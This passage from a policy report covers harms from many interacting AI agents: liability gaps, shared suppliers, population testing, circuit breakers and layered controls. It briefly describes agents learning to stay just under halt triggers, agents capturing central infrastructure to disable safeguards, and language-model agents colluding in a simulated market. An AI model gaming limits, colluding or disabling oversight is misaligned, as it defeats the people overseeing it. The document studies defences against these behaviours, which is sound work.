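The directive's biggest limit is the type of damage it covers. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for damage to property used only for work. Under the recitals, a purely financial loss cannot support a claim by itself. The hospital group and the wholesaler therefore can't recover their losses this way. Neither could a shopper who overpaid because pricing agents kept prices high, or a saver whose shares fell because other people's agents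 sold. Most harms from coupled systems in markets and supply chains are purely financial, so the directive matters mainly for hospitals and for accidents with machinery.

### Other laws in Europe and America

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have used it. But a claimant would have needed a careless defendant, and in the case of the medicine queue there may not be one. The withdrawal therefore made less difference to victims of collective harm than to people harmed by one badly run system.

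The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies but gives victims no right to compensation. It defines "systemic risk" as risk from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks. The Act's preamble mentions the effects of interaction, so a provider could reasonably include them in its assessment. But the rule applies to each model separately, so a thousand agents built on smaller models could disrupt a market without any of those models being covered.

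The AI Act also requires companies to keep automatic logs of high-risk systems, which would help an investigator. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and safety equipment in electricity supply but not ordering stock, so the agents in the example would probably stay outside these duties even after those dates.

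American law varies by state but has similar gaps. In most states, a victim who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts have not fully settled whether software is a product, and they usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a California court relaxed the requirement to prove which defendant caused the harm. Two hunters fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man, but nobody could prove which. The court held both liable unless one could clear himself. Both hunters had been careless, however, so the rule doesn't help a victim when each defendant took reasonable care.

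A Californian law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The hospital group could not make that argument about its agent, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### Contracts, insurance and shared blame

Lawmakers could leave the problem to the owners. The hospital group and the wholesaler might agree that no order may exceed the usual one by more than 10% without a phone call. The buying agent's first unusual order, for 225 packs instead of 100, would have triggered a call, and the clinic's patient would have been fine. Such a clause costs very little once somebody knows which loop to guard against, but finding that loop is expensive, and the two firms have little reason to pay for it. Contracts also become impractical in a market where every firm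 deals with every other, since 50 firms form 1,225 pairs.

Insurance can compensate victims without a long argument about fault. An insurer that covers many owners sees claims from all of them, so it might notice a pattern that no single owner could see, and charge more for risky agents. But insurers depend on claims being mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $10 million a year and seldom more than $17 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but many insurers could not survive the bad year. They would probably limit or exclude the cover, leaving victims uninsured against this kind of event.

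Joint liability would guarantee that a victim gets paid if lawmakers no longer required a defect or a careless act. How well it would prevent harm depends on who finally pays. The table uses the earlier figures of $200,000 for yearly harm and $70,000 for the repair, and its last three columns assume that patients get full compensation.

| Who bears the cost | No liability | Four equal shares | Vendor pays | Developer pays |
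|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hospital group | $25,000 | $62,500 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Wholesaler | $20,000 | $57,500 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor | $5,000 | $42,500 | $155,000 | $5,000 |
| Developer | $0 | $37,500 | $0 | $150,000 |

With equal shares, each owner still has less than $70,000 at stake, so none would make the repair alone. Together they would save $130,000 by making it, but they would have to agree on who does what, and each would prefer the others to pay. If the vendor has to pay for everything, it will make the repair without waiting for anyone.

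The duty does more good if it falls on whoever can find and fix the loop most cheaply, which here is the vendor. Placing it on the largest company, probably the developer in this case, sounds simpler. The developer would have a strong reason to act, but it doesn't know either agent's rule. It might ban customers from using its model to order medicine, which would prevent this loop but also a great deal of useful work. If the two agents had come from different vendors, no company would be the obvious choice, and a public body might have to look for the loop.

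### Suppliers that everyone shares

Regulators have done the most about suppliers that many financial firms share. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA shows how much these firms depend on other companies. DIGIT reports that 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full version.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the systems that firms consider most important | 35% | 53% |

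The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure counts relationships, so it doesn't measure how much work each supplier does. The regulators also warned that different firms had answered in different years. This makes the trend uncertain, but a rise from 35% to 53% is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Firms depend on suppliers far more than they let AI act autonomously. No more than 9% of firms in the full survey expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. For now, a failure at a shared supplier is a more immediate danger to British finance than a feedback loop between autonomous agents.

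A shared supplier can be good for every customer and still be bad for the system. Suppose 100 banks each run their own computers, and each bank is out of action one day a year. If the failures are independent, five or more banks will be down on the same day about once in 290 years. Now suppose all of them move to one cloud company that fails for a day every five years. Each bank has a fifth as much downtime, so its board has good reason to be pleased with the move, but once every five years all 100 banks are down on the same day.

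The supplier in this example is simply at fault, so the outage is not a collective harm in the strict sense. It can become one if a bank that can't send payments leaves other banks short of money they were counting on.

In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate such companies as *critical third parties*. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as the first four, designated from 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The Bank of England and two other regulators can demand information from these nine suppliers, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make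 and enforce rules for them. The powers cover only services that matter to the whole financial sector.

*Strengthening resilience across an increasingly interconnected financial system*, by Francis and Dixon, two of the regulators' directors, explains the reasoning. Earlier rules dealt mainly with how each firm handles disruption, including trouble at its suppliers, so regulators could miss that many firms had the same supplier. Firms attributed 27% of the incidents they reported to the FCA in 2025 to a third party, and 37% of those, or about one in ten of all reported incidents, were cyber-related. To find out which suppliers matter, the regulators also need to know which firms use which suppliers. Under new reporting rules, the FCA will collect data on incidents and suppliers, partly so that regulators can recommend further designations. That partly addresses the problem of scattered records,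 at least for finance.

The banks remain responsible under the new oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that firms must still check their suppliers and plan for failures. This is sensible, but a bank can do little about the danger that all its competitors have chosen the same supplier.

The EU has a similar scheme under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. European regulators published a first list of 19 critical technology suppliers that November. Bloomberg and the big cloud companies appear on both the British and European lists. The European Systemic Risk Board issued a further warning about systemic cyber risks on 7 July 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026).

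In August 2026, Andrew Bailey raised the same concern in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of large economies. Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also wrote that reliance on a few suppliers made a system-wide disruption more likely, and stressed that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines.

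The letter also covers dangers that don't depend on AI agents, such as fragile government debt markets and high asset prices. Its warning about AI, according to the summary in FSB (2026), is that the most advanced models could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks and so undermine confidence across markets. An AI-assisted attack on a cloud company is a different threat from trading agents that sell together, but the same concentration of suppliers makes both worse.

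Rules about disruption also miss a supplier whose service runs without interruption but leads its customers into the same mistake. BlackRock's designation is the most relevant to this problem, because many financial institutions use its Aladdin platform to manage investments. Regulators now have powers to deal with an Aladdin outage, but if the platform kept running and underestimated the same risk for every customer, there might be no incident to report until prices fell.

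None of the nine designated companies is known mainly for making AI models. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms. Designating a model developer would let regulators ask how quickly its service could recover from an outage. But regulators would have to test the agents at 40 banks together to learn whether they would all sell in response to the same bad news.

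## How coupled systems are tested and limited

Trading agents at 40 banks have to be tested together, because each agent's sales change the prices that the other 39 respond to. If each agent sells $1 billion of shares after a 3% fall, the combined $40 billion of sales pushes prices down further. A bank that tests only its own agent won't see that further fall.

In a *population test*, the tester chooses a mix of agents, links them through something they share (a market, a supplier's queue, a power line), applies a shock and measures the whole system. For a market, the tester measures how far the price falls, not how much each agent earns. The tester then repeats the shock with prices that the agents' sales don't affect. The coupling caused the difference between the two price falls.

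### What a population test can show

Suppose each of the 40 agents lowers the price by 0.1% when it sells. One agent sells as soon as it reads bad news. Another sells once the price has fallen by 0.1%, another at 0.2%, and so on up to 3.9%. Bad news makes all 40 sell, one after another, and the price falls by 4%. If the owner of the agent that sells at 0.1% changes its setting to 0.2%, the same news makes only one agent sell, and the price falls by 0.1%. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical crowd does not.

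A regulator who tested the second population would conclude that the market was safe, but one bank could make that conclusion wrong by changing one setting. Repeating the test with many mixes of agents helps. If 100 randomly drawn mixes all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of mixes drawn in the same way would fail, because if 3% did fail, the chance of all 100 passing would be only about 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). But this result covers only the kinds of agent that the tester thought to include.

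The owner of an AI agent rarely knows which other agents it will meet. Reid and colleagues suggest that the owner can test it against plausible stand-ins, such as copies of the same agent, but the results then depend heavily on the owner's guesses about the other agents. The researchers prefer joint tests, in which every organisation in a shared market has to enter its agent in a common test environment. An agent may still behave differently when real money is at stake. Tests also go out of date. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes a test against a handful of other agents, and six months later it competes with dozens for the same scarce slots.

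A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a simulated market collapses, the tester knows its agents can cause a collapse, and can change one link or setting at a time to find out what prevents it.

### The Bank of England's exercise with 50 firms

The largest exercise of this kind with real owners tested firms' plans rather than their software. The Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to two weeks of severe market stress, which began with a geopolitical crisis and included the default of a hedge fund. It ran several rounds to study how the firms' responses affected one another. The Bank reasoned that mathematical models cover the whole system but struggle to capture how firms behave under stress, while tests of single firms capture that behaviour but leave out the interactions between firms.

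The firms' combined actions made the initial shock worse. Many firms expected to raise extra cash through *repo*, short-term borrowing secured on assets such as government bonds, but the banks did not plan to lend all of it. A firm could not have discovered this shortfall from its own plans. Corporate bond sales outpaced demand. The government bond market coped, but if sales had increased, banks would soon have become unwilling to buy. Sarah Breeden said the exercise had shown, while there was still time to act, how stress in one market can cascade into another, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Non-Banks Are Underprepared for Times of Crisis, BOE Warns* (2024).

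Participants in the exercise accounted for more than 60% of trading in UK government bonds, which is good coverage. But the Bank of England warns that different starting positions, strategies or shocks would have led to different outcomes. The exercise also took 17 months from launch to final report, and an owner could replace an AI agent's model several times in that period. A second exercise began in December 2025, but the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page describes its subject as private markets, not AI.

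### What each measure acts on

The measures that researchers and regulators propose work on different mechanisms, so the right choice depends on which one a test has found.

| Measure | Mechanism it acts on | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Cascades, because the remaining parts can carry a failed part's load | Idle lines, beds or cash | Routine practice on grids (the N−1 rule) |
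| Delays | Feedback loops that are too fast for people | Slower response to real news | Kohli's simulated market |
| Varied settings | Many systems acting at the same moment | Some owners get a worse setting | Kohli's simulated market; used in German solar inverters |
| Different models | Correlated error | Some models may be less accurate | Small gains in tests of language models, none in Kohli's market |
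| Limits on how much agents do at once | Loops in which each action triggers more | Blocks some useful orders | Kohli's simulated market; spending caps in the beer game |
| Shared data | Firms misreading one another's reactions | Less secrecy, easier collusion | Helped in the beer game; shared storm warnings backfired |
| Coordinator | Conflict and miscoordination | Everyone depends on it | Experiments with language models |

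Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and a measure that helps in one sector can do damage in another. Delays gave Kohli's simulated market time to absorb sales, but a rule that made a shop wait two weeks before sending each order would lengthen its lead time from two weeks to four. With a five-week average of sales, this would raise the variance ratio in the formula for the bullwhip effect from 2.12 to 3.88.

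In an example from Reid and colleagues, one energy company cuts its price slightly and many households' agents switch to it at once. The company raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next cheapest company. Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays and automatic limits on switching. Giving the agents different settings would also work. If 300,000 agents could each switch only on their own assigned day of the month, about 10,000 would move each day and the company could predict the demand, though some households would pay the old price for a few weeks longer.

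### Halting a whole market

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity once it crosses a set limit. US exchanges adopted market-wide ones after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, provided this happens before 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

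The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading once in 1997, under an earlier version of the rule, and four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and closing falls.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 am | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 am | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 am | 12% |
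| 18 | 12:56:17 pm | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had started trading. The working group, made up of exchanges and the industry's own regulator with advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members run the system they were judging. The group also had no comparable days without halts, so it is hard to know how much of the calm was due to them.

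The main worry about circuit breakers is the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and an investor plans to sell that afternoon. If the market halts first, the investor can't sell until trading resumes, and won't know at what price it will. Selling immediately avoids that risk, but it pushes the index closer to the 7% threshold and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

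*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behaviour mathematically, comparing markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices were generally lower with a breaker and swung more as they approached the limit. The researchers also examined trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash, and found that volatility and trading both rose as the market neared a halt. This fits the model, but a market that has already fallen 6% would probably be turbulent even without a breaker.

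The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Both findings could be right, since a 15-minute pause threatens investors much less than a closure until the next day.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a stricter rule at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. When trading resumed after the 15-minute pause, prices took only seven minutes to reach the 7% limit, as Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, and the market was open for only 14 minutes in total, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock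 markets?* (2016). The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

After the first pause, a further move of two percentage points would close the Chinese market and leave investors unable to trade until the next day, compared with a gap of 13 points in the United States. China's limits were also too tight for a market whose prices often swing widely. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

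The circuit breaker probably did not start the sell-off. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors a separate reason to worry. In Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for China's securities regulator said that the breaker was not the main cause but had done more harm than good. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed it in reaching a realistic price. Researchers still disagree about how much the 7% limit itself led investors to sell.

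Hui Chen, who co-wrote the study of the magnet effect, recommends wider limits for markets that normally swing more. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, also reports Chen's view that regulators should look at direct signs of disorderly trading as well as prices. Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder before the halts of March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* makes a theoretical case for a related change by showing that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect.

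AI agents could make the effect stronger, because software can calculate the distance to a limit and sell within milliseconds. They could also learn to stay just below the limit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, therefore recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. They also recommend several levels of response, from higher fees for a few very active agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. Such levels can interfere with one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of the limits on individual shares grew six-fold when the whole market came within 3% of a halt, though the evidence came from only a small group of shares.

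### When stopping is itself harmful

Closing a share market for 15 minutes is tolerable because investors still own their shares when it reopens. Patients and electricity customers can't wait so easily. Suppose 20 patients an hour arrive at an emergency department, whose staff can assess 24 an hour with AI software and 15 without it. Switching the software off for two hours leaves ten patients waiting, and the department needs another two and a half hours to clear the queue after the software is back on.

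A better halt would stop the systems from interacting while keeping the service running. If hospitals' software was sending ambulances back and forth, a dispatcher could fix each hospital's share of new patients while every hospital kept its own triage model. If car-charging agents were all scheduling charging for the same cheap hour, the network company could hold each charger at its current power. Operators would have to choose these fallbacks in advance, and a fixed setting can be wrong. The fixed reactive-power ratio at many Spanish plants contributed to the April 2025 blackout.

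Restarting a system needs as much care as stopping it. Car chargers that all resume at once could overload the local network, so they should start at different times. US exchanges resume trading in halted shares with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. They also run industry-wide practice halts four times a year. A hospital would need similar drills, since staff who always use the software may forget how to work without it.

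How sure should an operator be before stopping a system? Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting early on incomplete information when harm could spread quickly. Their reason is that the cost of delay often multiplies, while the cost of early action usually only adds up. Suppose an ordering system has lost $100,000, perhaps because of a spreading fault that doubles the loss every ten minutes. An investigation would take an hour, by which time a real fault would have cost $6.4 million. Stopping the system costs $500,000. Stopping at once is the better choice if the chance of a real fault is above

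0.5 / (6.3 + 0.5), or about 7%.

If stopping did $10 million of harm, as it might in a hospital, the chance would have to be above 61%. Kolt and colleagues draw mainly on comparisons with pandemics and climate policy and leave setting actual thresholds to future work. China's experience also shows that early action can do harm, because people respond to the rule itself.

### Four layers, fines and shared rules

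*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, has a more ambitious aim than preventing market crashes. Tomašev and colleagues think that AI as capable as people might first appear as a network of specialised agents, with no single agent for anyone to test. They propose four layers of protection:

- The market where agents deal with one another would have controlled connections to the outside world, fees for actions that burden others, and circuit breakers.
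- Each agent would have to meet minimum standards, including a reliable way to shut it down.
- Software and independent people would monitor the whole market for new kinds of failure.
- Laws, insurance and international agreements would apply from outside.

Several layers are used because no single one is good enough. If each layer misses 10% of failures and the misses are independent, only one failure in 10,000 gets through all four. But if 2% of failures get past every layer for the same reason, about one in 50 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues state that the misses need to be largely uncorrelated, which would be hard to achieve if several layers used the same AI model to detect problems. They also acknowledge that many of the measures don't yet exist in usable form, and that a closed market for agents has little economic value unless it affects the real world.

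*Institutional AI* extends the idea of rules and penalties by proposing a public list of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and of the behaviour that moves it from one state to another. The simplest version has two states and about three settings, but it punishes a small pricing oddity as severely as deliberate manipulation. A version with four states can distinguish the two, but it has 18 or more settings that someone has to get right.

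A fine removes the temptation to break a rule if it is larger than the most an agent could gain by breaking it. For the ten farms that share a reservoir, the fine had to be more than $80 for each extra hour of pumping. This assumes the monitor catches every violation. If it catches one in four, the fine has to be more than $320 for each extra hour.

This proposal has been tested, but only in simulation. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, pairs of language-model agents decided how much of several products to sell, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When software monitored the public results and applied penalties, the share fell to 5.6% (5 of 90 runs). However, the researchers knew from earlier work what kind of collusion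 to look for, which a real regulator often wouldn't. A written ban may also work with some models, since agents running on GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction not to collude in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

A penalty can deter agents only if they know about it, which seems to conflict with Tomašev and colleagues' secret triggers. A regulator could partly reconcile the two by publishing what is forbidden and the size of the fine while keeping the details of its monitoring secret. The conflict is harder to resolve for market-wide halts, because investors have good reason to want to know when they might be unable to sell.

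Reid and colleagues focus on who could apply such measures. An organisation that runs all the agents can impose them itself. Organisations that share a market can write them into its rules. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to halt agents across many platforms, and an operator that tried might have no legal protection against claims from customers who lost money.

### A controller that everyone depends on

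Central control adds a single point of failure. If one controller directs 40 banks' agents, a mistake it makes affects every bank at once. A controller is also an attractive target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

Every market-wide trading halt in the United States depends on one number, the value of the S&P 500. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently as a backup. A backup protects against a computer failure, but not against a badly chosen limit, because the same limit would be used with both calculations. Shared flaws could also weaken AI monitors. Kolt and colleagues argue that automated oversight may become necessary because people can't check so many systems by hand, but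 a monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks could miss the errors they all make.

The objection is much stronger against a controller that issues every order than against a body that writes rules for others to follow. Germany's revised solar inverters respond to the grid's frequency on their own, so they would keep working if every control room lost its connection. But the old 50.2-hertz limit was also a central rule, and it created a risk because so many inverters followed it at once. A rule-making body can reduce that risk by giving owners a range of settings instead of one, and by testing large numbers of their systems together before the rule takes effect.
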